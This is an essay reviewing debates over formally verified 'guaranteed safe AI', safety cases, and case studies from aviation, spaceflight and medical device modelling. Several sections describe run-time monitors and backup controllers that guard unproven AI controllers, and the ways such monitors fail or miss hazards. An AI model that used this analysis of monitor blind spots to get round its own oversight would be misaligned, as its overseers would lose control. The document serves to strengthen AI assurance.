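*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes similar arguments against guaranteed safe AI. One example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to rule out design errors in the computer, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. Eliminating every software failure would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

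Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025), without speaking for the other contributors to the original proposal. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a sound over-approximation is enough. For example, a claim that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be true without being precise.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure a human body in enough detail to supply a simulation's *initial conditions*, the state from which it starts. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the organ, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes. Ammann again replies that only precise predictions require complete data. Keeping the tank from overflowing requires knowing the water level and the greatest possible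 flow, but not the position of every molecule. This is a good reply where a few measurable quantities control the outcome, but it is much weaker where small details matter. For example, whether a message persuades someone to do something dangerous may depend on details of that person's life.

Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that a machine for making DNA could come with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson objects that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

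As a shortcut, Ammann proposes that the model check every pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus would be unable to infect people. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, because it is an over-approximation. It replaces an impossible simulation with many smaller ones, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which somebody uses a gene-editing tool to insert the sequence directly into a human cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal, is more pessimistic still, and estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

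Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the original proposal, offered a more modest plan in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is more convincing because the world model no longer has to include the human body. But the board would still have to judge whether each sequence is safe, and the proof would not cover that judgement.

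Dickson's last objection is a practical version of Fetzer's. Even if a proof is valid, a regulator still needs to know that the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann replies that developers can use cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, and can build hardware that resists tampering. These methods could show that a server is running the program the verifier checked, but not that a valve closes as quickly as the proof assumes, so Dickson seems right that physical systems would also need continuing inspection.

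### Useful bounds without certainty

Dickson says most advocates of guaranteed safe AI believe that proofs can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal itself asks only for a measurable limit on the probability of harm. Dickson had some grounds for the complaint, since an earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro presented proofs as apparently the only hope of guaranteed control over advanced AI. But neither side is really defending certainty. Dickson would find it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, and Ammann does not promise complete safety.

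A stronger claim is that nobody can obtain a *useful* bound on what happens in an open system. Hatfield-Dodds comes close to this claim in a comment on Ammann's reply, where he says it is "risible" to think that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. A bound can be useless because it is false, like the tank designers' first limit on the flow, or because it is too loose, like a limit that would never let the designers open the valve.

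The argument from Oreskes and colleagues does not establish this stronger claim. In the leaking tank, engineers can't tell from any filling log whether 0.6 or 1.2 litres flow in each second. But suppose the pump can't deliver more than 2 litres per second. If the controller opens the valve only at 80 litres or below, the tank is safe under both models and under any other combination of inflow and leak within that limit. The engineers still need evidence about the pump, but they can test it directly. They don't have to identify the true model, as long as they can find a limit that holds in all the plausible ones. Whether they can find one depends on the kind of system.

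With software they often can, because engineers design computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions. Dickson's points about bodies and missing measurements hardly apply to a program that sorts a list, and Fetzer's point about physical computers applies only weakly. Smith's point about specifications still matters. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a formally proved program that pads text to a given width but prints three dashes too few in front of a certain Hebrew letter, because it counts each of the letter's three small marks as a character.

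Physical machines are harder because engineers know their inputs only approximately and parts wear out, so the objections of Oreskes and colleagues apply. Ammann thinks that guaranteed safe AI suits systems such as electricity grids, which scientists understand well and in which small disturbances do not usually grow out of control. In one arrangement Ammann describes, a complicated controller runs the system while a simple one stands by. The proof has to show only that, over the next two steps or so, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. For the tank, where shutting the valve is always safe, the designers would need a limit on the flow over only the next 20 seconds. The arrangement would not help a spacecraft seconds from the surface of Mars, which has no safe action comparable to shutting the valve.

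Hatfield-Dodds approves of run-time monitors but says they would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI", but not of the method, because its guarantees hold only relative to a model.

All the sceptics' arguments apply to AI systems that act among people, and Ammann largely agrees with them about such systems. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Nor does Ammann consider it promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, though it may work where many people's actions average out. Smith made almost the same distinction in 1985, giving the example that telephone companies can model how people use their lines but not what they say on them.

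The discussion under Ammann's reply considers how to bound even an AI system's effect on people. Ammann had suggested requiring a proof that the system's answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have just one bit of information to influence people with. A commenter asked how to construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows what that number should be. The one-bit limit might suit an engineering problem with a single solution, but it would make a chatbot useless because almost any question in ordinary conversation has many acceptable answers.

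Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of current and future AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Ammann answers that proofs for power grids, water supplies and software would limit the damage that a dangerous AI system or a malicious person could do. ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity fits this narrower aim, although Ammann gave other reasons for it. The answer is plausible, but a proof that a grid's software has no exploitable bugs is evidence about the grid. If a regulator had to decide whether to approve a general-purpose AI system that might attack the grid, or talk an operator into shutting the grid down, the proof would cover only attacks through that software.

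## The view that a proof is one part of a safety case

Safety engineers would put a proof about the grid's software in a safety case, alongside evidence about the hardware, the operators and everything else the proof takes for granted. On this view, a proof establishes one claim in a longer argument that the system is safe, and each of the proof's assumptions is another claim that needs its own evidence. The clearest precedent comes from aviation, where authorities have accepted proofs in place of some tests on passenger aircraft.

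### What a proof may replace on an aircraft

Makers of software for commercial aircraft follow a standard called DO-178. Its 1992 version relied heavily on testing, and projects could spend up to seven times more on checking the software than on other development work, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). The 2011 revision came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which allows proofs to replace some tests.

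Engineers start with requirements for the whole system, turn these into increasingly detailed software requirements, and write source code to meet them. A compiler translates the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Conventionally, engineers review every step up to and including the source code, and test the executable code. Under DO-333, a proof may replace the reviews and part of the testing.

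Airbus has replaced tests of individual functions in this way for parts of the critical software on its A380 and A350 airliners. An engineer writes down mathematically what a function must do for every permitted input, writes the function, and gives both to a proof tool. The proof is about the source code, so Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to check that compilation preserved the proved property. It still tests how the functions work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that, even with this extra work, the proofs take less effort overall than the tests they replaced.

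In return, the developer has to justify the method. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) set out the conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while helping to draft the supplement. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption, such as limits on the data the software will receive. For the water tank, one assumption would be that the pipe delivers at most 1 litre per second, and the designers would still have to justify it even if the proof were accepted.

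The supplement also covers omissions. Engineers who test software measure which parts of the code their tests run, because code that no test runs may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unrequested feature. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 requires other checks. For example, the developer has to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and has to review the code for unneeded parts. These checks can show that the written requirements leave no gaps between them, but as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge, formal methods can't find every missing requirement.

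A simplified model can also make a proof misleading. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, gives the example of a device that controls electrical power. Inputs x and y each switch the power on, and input z switches it off. If engineers leave y out of the model, they can prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false. A model without y would be acceptable only if it allowed the power to come on at any time. The draft supplement called this a *conservative representation*, which is much the same as a sound over-approximation. Joyce thought it was unclear what would count as an acceptable demonstration that a formal model is conservative. His concern was about software requirements, and it would be much greater for a model of the world.

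Developers must still do some testing, however much they prove. Brown and colleagues expected tests to remain the main way of checking executable code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry user group, later explained in its note *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) that using proofs doesn't change what the developer has to show about that code.

DO-333 covers only part of what a regulator of AI would need. Joyce points out that DO-178 is not itself a safety standard. The safety requirements come from a separate process, and DO-178 is used to check whether the software implements them correctly. A regulator who borrowed these rules would have a good procedure for judging the proof and a firm principle that somebody must justify the world model, but no scale like those of V&V 40 and NASA for deciding how much justification is enough.

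### Separate branches for the proof and the world model

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed *Assurance 2.0*, a stricter way of writing safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they write that it is not enough to say "it has been proved correct" or "it has been tested". Engineers would have to run an airliner's software for about 115,000 years to show by testing alone that it fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A proof can give them strong prior confidence in the software, so that a feasible amount of testing is enough, but they then have to explain why the proof deserves that confidence.

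An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree. The claim to be established is at the top, the claims that support it are below, and the evidence is at the bottom. A simple case for the water tank might look like this:

```
The tank does not overflow in normal use
|
|-- 1. In the world model, the level never passes 100 litres
|      Evidence: the proof certificate, accepted by a checker
|
|-- 2. The real tank does nothing that the model rules out
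|   |-- 2a. The pipe delivers at most 1 litre per second
|   |       Evidence: flow tests at the highest mains pressure
|   |-- 2b. The gauge reads correctly at least every 10 seconds
|   |       Evidence: calibration records and timing tests
|   `-- Side-claim: there is no other way to depart from the model
|           Evidence: a survey of the pipework, a hazard analysis
|
`-- 3. The installed controller is the one in the proof
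       Evidence: a comparison of the programs, tests on the valve
```

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. Claims 2a and 2b don't entail claim 2, because water might come in some other way. The *side-claim* rules this out, and the forgotten second pipe would make it false. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) list model fidelity as a typical subject of side-claims, and say that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

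Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from codebreaking work in the Second World War, is

weight = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose a flow test has a 95% chance of giving a satisfactory result if the pipe respects its limit, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 19, and the weight, using logarithms to base 10, is about 1.3. A month in which the valve never opened near 90 litres has a weight near 0.

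By the same measure, the proof certificate has no weight as evidence for claim 2a, because the verifier would have produced it whatever the real pipe delivered. So however much a developer strengthens the first branch, this does not strengthen the second or reduce the model's influence.

The method records doubts in the tree. A reviewer who suspects a second pipe attaches a *defeater*, a recorded objection, to the side-claim. Until somebody investigates, the side-claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. If a survey finds no second pipe, the objection stays on file as refuted. If the survey finds one, the top claim remains unsupported but isn't shown to be false, since the tank might be safe for some other reason. The developer then has to change the tank or the argument.

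A developer may accept a doubt as *residual* if the risk from it is small enough, but small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not. The case is finished when nobody can think of a credible doubt that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what people can think of. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that somebody diligently carried out a recognised hazard analysis. Such an analysis makes a forgotten pipe less likely but does not rule it out.

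### Safety cases for advanced AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models. It distinguishes doubts about the quality of the evidence from *contextual doubts*, which concern conditions outside the developer's control and the case's assumptions about them. Contextual doubts can grow after release. For example, a company's assumption that only trained staff use its AI system might be true in January but false by June. The paper suggests continuing to check the case while the system operates.

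In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that much work on AI asks the wrong question, and that the goal should be to assure the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This is close to the FDA's insistence on a context of use, and it suits proofs fairly well. If a language model writes a program for a stated purpose, a separate tool can try to prove the program correct, and if the proof fails, the tool can return a counterexample so that the language model can try again. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this arrangement in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). They find general-purpose AI much harder because its developers don't know where people will use it and can't anticipate the hazards. In the tree, the side-claim that every hazard has been identified would have very little support.

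Researchers have also not yet connected the branches very well. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which covers the validation of AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards and do not link requirements, simulations and evidence from operation in a form an auditor could follow. It concludes that monitoring during operation is necessary but can't replace the other evidence.

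### How a monitor and a backup controller work

A run-time monitor can reduce what a safety case has to establish in advance. Suppose a learned controller that nobody can prove anything about now runs the tank. It can request to open the valve at any time, but a simple monitor checks each request, and a backup controller can override the learned one by shutting the valve. The valve takes 4 seconds to close, and water flows at the full rate until then. If the monitor lets the valve open at 86 litres, the level can reach 96 by the next reading and 100 by the time the valve has closed. The monitor therefore refuses any request made when the level is above 86 litres.

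The designers now need a proof only about the monitor and the backup, because no command from the learned controller can bypass them. The arrangement therefore appeals to people who want guarantees about systems they don't understand. But the second branch of the tree remains, because the proof still assumes a limit on the flow and now also assumes a closing time for the valve. If wear increases that time to 8 seconds, the level can reach 104 litres.

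The monitor can check the flow assumption during operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. The table gives these details for the tank.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The pipe delivers at most 1 litre per second |
| The signal and how often it updates | A flow meter, every second |
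| The rule for deciding that the assumption has failed | Any reading above 0.95, to allow for error in the meter |
| The response and its deadline | Shut the valve within 4 seconds |
| Who must resolve the event | The site engineer, before the valve reopens |

Automatic emergency braking in cars is a working example. A simple sensor such as a radar detects an obstacle, and a control rule based on the car's dynamics applies the brakes, whatever the driver or the self-driving software is doing. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They don't report how often the system misses an obstacle or brakes unnecessarily, which a regulator would need to know.

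Even this simple guard contains a small world model. At 80 miles per hour, a car that can slow by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 91 metres. If a wet road reduces that rate to 4, the car needs about 160 metres. On a wet road, a guard using the dry-road rate would brake correctly according to its model, but the car would still hit the obstacle. But an engineer can measure braking on wet roads directly, which is much easier than validating a model of everything the self-driving software might meet.

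Simple guards also have drawbacks. Emergency braking may respond to a false alarm or cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding another layer between the main system and the emergency braking system. For example, the main system may classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle system that cannot confidently identify the object could change lanes earlier. Its developers would have to show only that it reduces the number of emergencies, which takes less evidence than showing that it prevents every collision.

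### Where monitors fail

A monitor can detect only changes in what it measures. The flow meter on the main pipe would not detect water from a second pipe. The level gauge would, because the level would rise while the valve was shut, but the backup could not stop the rise, since its only action is to shut the valve. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) therefore calls for checks that a backup action is still feasible, as well as checks that the model still applies.

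A monitor can miss the same hazards as the system it guards. Some monitors for self-driving cars test each proposed manoeuvre against the car's own model of the road. If the cameras have missed a pedestrian, the test will leave out the pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must either provide assurance for that model or base the monitor on a different one they can trust.

Some warnings come too late to be useful, as with the water tank that has already overflowed. This problem seems especially serious for AI systems that deal with people. Someone may act on a chatbot's dangerous advice days after reading it, and no backup controller can undo their having read it. The monitor would have to recognise the danger before the message was sent, which would require the kind of model of people that the sceptics doubt anyone can build.

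Monitors can also fail, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and operators who receive too many alerts. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs another branch to show that the monitor works. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides this branch into the claims that the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted conditions and that the recovery action brings it back. In the template's example, the designers allow machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because they need more confidence in the guards.

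### Persuasive cases with weak evidence

Developers write safety cases to get systems approved, so they have an incentive to look for supporting evidence and to stop when they find it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, acknowledge that some people consider this confirmation bias a built-in weakness of the method. Good presentation can make the bias worse. In the slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" and also asks whether AI would write better cases than people do. AI would write them faster, and a regulator might soon have to read long, fluent arguments that no human engineer has thought through.

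Accurate evidence can still support the wrong conclusion. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count left out the aircraft that had not come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning aircraft had fewer holes. A developer could make the same mistake by validating a world model only on runs that the monitor allowed to finish, since the monitor would have stopped the runs in which the model was most likely to be wrong.

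Adding numbers to a safety case doesn't necessarily help. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier method multiplied the confidence in the separate claims. With four claims at 95% each, it gave 81%, and deleting the branch about the world model raised the figure to 86%. A reader who saw only the percentage would miss the deletion, but Bloomfield and Rushby's logical check would catch it, because the remaining claims would no longer entail the top one. They no longer recommend the multiplication method for general use.

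Their main defence against bias is to have developers actively search for defeaters and record them in the case. One way to find defeaters is to write a *countercase*, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong objection to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that countercases, like their other ways of finding and managing objections, still need evaluation, so it would be premature to assume that the approach reliably exposes weak evidence. If a case is built on a proof, a regulator could at least tell the opposing team to spend nearly all its time on the second and third branches, because a small program can check the first.

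## Whether validation evidence holds outside the tested conditions

A team arguing that a system is unsafe would probably start with the conditions the developer tested the world model in, because they rarely match the conditions of use. For example, the engineers measured the tank's flow at midday but need to know it at three in the morning. The graded schemes treat this mismatch as a gap that a developer can sometimes justify. Sceptics in the tradition of Oreskes and colleagues reply that a good fit in one set of conditions does not guarantee a good fit in another. Cases from medicine and spaceflight support both sides.

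### Listing the gaps

Medical modellers often can't test a model under the conditions in which it will be used, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, found no well-established way to judge whether tests under other conditions were relevant, so they proposed one. In outline, the developer lists the conditions and measured quantities of the validation beside those of the intended use, then treats each difference as a separate question to answer with evidence or specialists' judgement. Developers can also make the list before doing any experiments, to see which experiments would close the most important gaps.

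Viceconti and colleagues point out that the quantity that matters may be impossible to measure inside the body, so experimenters have to validate the model on a different one.

Even when validation data come from people, there can be many gaps between those data and the model's intended use. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* (Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues, 2022) describes a tuberculosis model meant to predict which dose of a new vaccine, given alongside drugs, produces the strongest immune response in patients with the disease. The researchers plan to validate the model against an earlier trial of one such vaccine at three sites in South Africa. The last column of the table lists questions a reviewer might ask.

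| | Validation trial | Intended use | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 96 people with a latent infection and no sign of active disease | Patients with tuberculosis | Does active disease change the response to the vaccine? |
| Age | 18 to 50 | Virtual patients aged 10 to 80 | Do children and older people respond in the same way? |
| Time | 63 days | Treatment lasting roughly 1 to 20 months | Does the response fade or build up later? |
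| Product | One vaccine at three doses | New vaccines at other doses | Does the model represent the new vaccine's mechanism correctly? |
| Quantity | Immune response in the blood | The same response, as a sign that the vaccine works | Does a stronger response mean a better recovery? |

Curreli and colleagues rate the model's influence as low because clinical studies will largely determine the dose. They hope to eventually use the model to reduce the number of people in such trials. That would not widen the gaps, but it would leave fewer patients in whom a mistake could be detected.

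Modellers using V&V 40 grade gaps in the tested conditions separately from gaps in the measured quantities. In *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, a team that modelled blood flow around an implanted heart pump gave itself the top grade for measuring the right quantities, but the second-highest for the range of conditions, because its experiments covered only some of the pump's operating points. The team considered these grades sufficient for a medium-risk use, but wrote that riskier uses would need top grades.

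Some models have a lot of validation evidence but no stated use to compare it with. Researchers have published more than a hundred models of the electrical activity of heart cells, mostly for general purposes. In *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology*, Pathmanathan and Gray (2018) call comparisons with data for such models "general validation evidence" and argue that it does not justify calling a model validated. If one company sold the same world model to many AI developers, each developer would presumably still have to list the gaps between the evidence and its own intended use.

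### The foam that hit Columbia

In January 2003 a block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried to work out whether the damage was dangerous. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation led to NASA's credibility standard.

To estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside, analysts at Boeing used an equation called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives it as

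p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

where p is the depth of the damage, L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had developed the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids, adapted it to shuttle tiles by 1985, and compared it with tests using small pieces of ice and foam.

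| Quantity | Validated range | Analysis for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam was therefore 400 times larger than the largest test piece, or 640 times larger by the analysts' upper estimate of its size, 20 by 16 by 6 inches. For a given shape and speed, the equation makes the depth proportional to the diameter, and nobody had checked that this still held for a piece 6 inches across. The tests had also used single tiles, whereas the shuttle carried them in groups. A reviewer who only counted the quantities inside the validated range might still have been reassured, because three of the five were.

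Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small pieces, so they considered it conservative. The equation also left out a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone all the way through. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and doubted that it suited a piece this large.

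The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon, and the analysts used a similar equation for it. The test data came from ice cylinders of about 2.3 cubic inches. The equation indicated that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. On one possible path, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not break through even at that angle. Some engineers were uneasy about this judgement, but nobody analysed the edge again, and the managers never received a full account of the uncertainties.

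In July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel from the edge of a wing. According to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, the foam punched a hole about 40 centimetres across, surprising the testers, who had only cracked a panel in an earlier attempt. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that foam had critically damaged the wing's edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging such damage.

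The accident was only partly the result of trusting a model too far from its data. Both equations gave alarming results, and the analysts overrode them. They assumed that Crater always errs on the cautious side, but it had only been shown to do so for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. Mendizábal Sanz could not put a confidence level on the same kind of assumption in reactor licensing.

Developers of a proof could make a similar mistake. A verifier that uses a sound over-approximation will sometimes find a violation that is only an artefact of the model, and a developer under pressure may dismiss a real violation as an artefact too. It would be safer to require evidence from the conditions under which the violation occurs before anyone dismisses it.

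### Twenty-eight simulations of one nozzle

Columbia's analysts had no measurements for large pieces of foam. The FDA arranged a much easier test, in which three laboratories measured the same flow that modellers were trying to predict. Fluid passed through a simple nozzle with a throat 4 millimetres wide that suddenly opened out, a shape that resembles parts of catheters and syringes and can damage red blood cells. 28 groups from around the world simulated the flow at five flow rates, which covered both smooth and turbulent flow, without seeing the measurements.

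*FDA's Nozzle Numerical Simulation Challenge* reports that the simulations differed considerably from one another and from the measurements. Many groups did well with the slowest, smoothest flow, but only two matched the measured speed along the centre line at one of the faster rates. The equations of fluid flow are well established, but modellers still have to choose a grid and an approximation for turbulence, and in this study each group made its own choices. *FDA Benchmark Medical Device Flow Models for CFD Validation*, which covers this study and a later one on a blood pump, found the largest disagreements in speed mostly where the flow separates from the wall. Engineers have linked such disturbed flow to blood damage, so the models tended to be least accurate in the regions that matter most for predicting that damage.

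The measurements were also uncertain. Hariharan (2011) estimated an uncertainty of about 15% in speeds measured where the flow was between smooth and turbulent, even with careful control of the flow rate, the fluid and the turbulence at the inlet. A modeller whose results differed from the measurements by 10% might not have been wrong.

In *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017), Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues asked how much model error a regulator could accept. The same error matters more near a safety limit, so they compared the error with the distance between the model's prediction and the level of stress that damages blood cells.

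The researchers applied this test to their own simulation at two flow rates, with Reynolds numbers of 3,500 and 6,500. The *Reynolds number* rises with speed and indicates how readily a flow becomes turbulent. Agreement with the measurements was not good enough on its own to validate the model at either flow rate. Once the researchers took the distance from the limit into account, the model passed at 3,500 but failed at 6,500 in certain places where the stress came close to the limit. A model that was adequate at one flow rate was therefore inadequate for the same purpose, in the same nozzle, at a rate less than twice as high.

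The result at 3,500 covers only damage from the fluid's viscosity. Turbulence can also damage cells, and Hariharan and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply where turbulence is the main cause. They suggest that more measurements, or more precise ones, could validate the model at the higher rate. This approach seems sensible for a world model too, but it requires an agreed limit and measurements taken near it. Nobody could deliberately collect those measurements for an AI system whose worst failures would kill people.

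### A simulator that replaced animal trials

The closest precedent for a regulator trusting a world model to test a controller comes from diabetes treatment. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and an *artificial pancreas* supplies it by reading a glucose sensor and adjusting a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of the animal trials that normally precede the first human tests of such a controller.

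Kovatchev and colleagues describe the simulator in *In silico preclinical trials* (2009), which Parvinian and colleagues cite as an example of evaluating a controller entirely by computer. The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and it also models glucose sensor errors and the pump. The developers based the virtual patients on data from real people and chose them to cover the variation among people with the disease. They also showed that simulated glucose rose and fell after meals much as it does in patients.

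The FDA accepted the simulator only as a way to discard poor controllers or to support an application to try a promising one in people. Trials in people still had to show that the controller worked with real sensors and in real conditions, including exercise, illness and badly estimated meals. A later version of the simulator added changes in insulin sensitivity over the course of a day, so a controller that did well in the original had not been tested against those changes.

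The alternative to the simulator was animal testing, and animals also differ from human patients, so a model built on human data didn't have to be perfect to be at least as informative. AI regulators have no such standard of comparison for catastrophic failures. Being at least as good as what came before would therefore be a very weak reason to use a world model to certify an advanced AI system.

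### Patient models with little data behind them

Intensive care devices use similar controllers to adjust fluids, blood-pressure drugs, ventilation or anaesthesia. Parvinian and colleagues found that the evidence for published models in this field was very uneven, with no clear link between what a model was used for and how thoroughly researchers had tested it.

Some of the data sets were very small. Kashihara and colleagues fitted a model of a blood-pressure drug to three animal experiments and showed the comparison between model and data for only one animal. Pomprapa and colleagues calibrated a breathing model on one healthy person with a normal body mass index. Méndez and colleagues used 15 anaesthesia patients to build their model and 10 to test it, but they showed the model's fit for only one patient and did not make clear which group that patient came from. Kharisov and colleagues fitted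 another anaesthesia model to selected parts of each patient's record, and the model did not appear to follow the data outside those parts.

Doctors can't make a critically ill patient bleed to test a model, and such patients differ from one another and change from hour to hour. Researchers therefore use animals, healthy volunteers or short experiments, none of which fully matches the conditions in which the model would be used. A model fitted to one fixed loss of blood followed by a steady infusion may fail when a patient bleeds in bursts. A short experiment can also miss a slow response that matters the next day.

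Researchers often adapted older models for new purposes. Several groups took an established model of how blood pressure responds to the drug nitroprusside and varied its parameters to represent more and less sensitive patients. This is a reasonable way to challenge a controller, but they rarely checked that the model still behaved like a patient at the new settings. A controller might pass a hundred such variations even if most of them were unrealistic, and the number of simulated patients would then make the testing look more thorough than it was.

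Many groups also used one model both to design a controller and to evaluate it. Designers like simple models and often *linearize* them, meaning that they treat a response as proportional to its cause, although real bodies don't respond that way. Testing the controller on the same simplified model may therefore reveal little about its safety. Parvinian and colleagues say that most of the design studies asked whether a controller can be designed with a given model, not whether it should be. They rate the risk as medium when a model only helps to design a controller, because animal studies and other tests will follow, and as high when the model alone determines whether the controller is ready for patients. A developer of guaranteed safe AI who trained a system inside a world model and then proved it safe in the same model would be in the high-risk position.

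### Why some gaps did less harm

The same degree of doubt about a model is much easier to accept when a supervised and reversible test comes next, so the size of a gap alone does not explain which gaps caused trouble. The diabetes simulator left out much of ordinary life, but the FDA could reasonably accept it because any controller that passed would next face a trial in a small number of people, where doctors would have had a chance to notice anything the simulator had missed and step in. By contrast, the next test after the Crater analysis was re-entry with a crew on board.

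For an AI system, a regulator could copy the diabetes sequence by accepting a proof as grounds for a limited trial, and the trial's results as grounds for wider use. This is an inference from the medical case, and no regulator has adopted it. The sequence would suit a system that controls a building's heating, where people can watch the system and switch it off. It would be less useful for failures that appear only at full scale, or only when an AI system has enough access to cause serious damage, because a limited trial would not include those conditions.

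A proof also needs evidence over a wider range of conditions than a simulation does. An engineer who runs 59 simulations relies on the model in 59 situations, whereas a proof relies on it in every situation the model allows, including some far from any experiment. One false statement in the model about those situations can invalidate the conclusion. But a proof can also narrow the range of conditions that need evidence. If the verifier shows that a pump's controller never lets the flow through the nozzle rise above a Reynolds number of 3,500, the developer doesn't need a model that works at 6,500, where the validation failed. The lower flow rates would still need their own checks.

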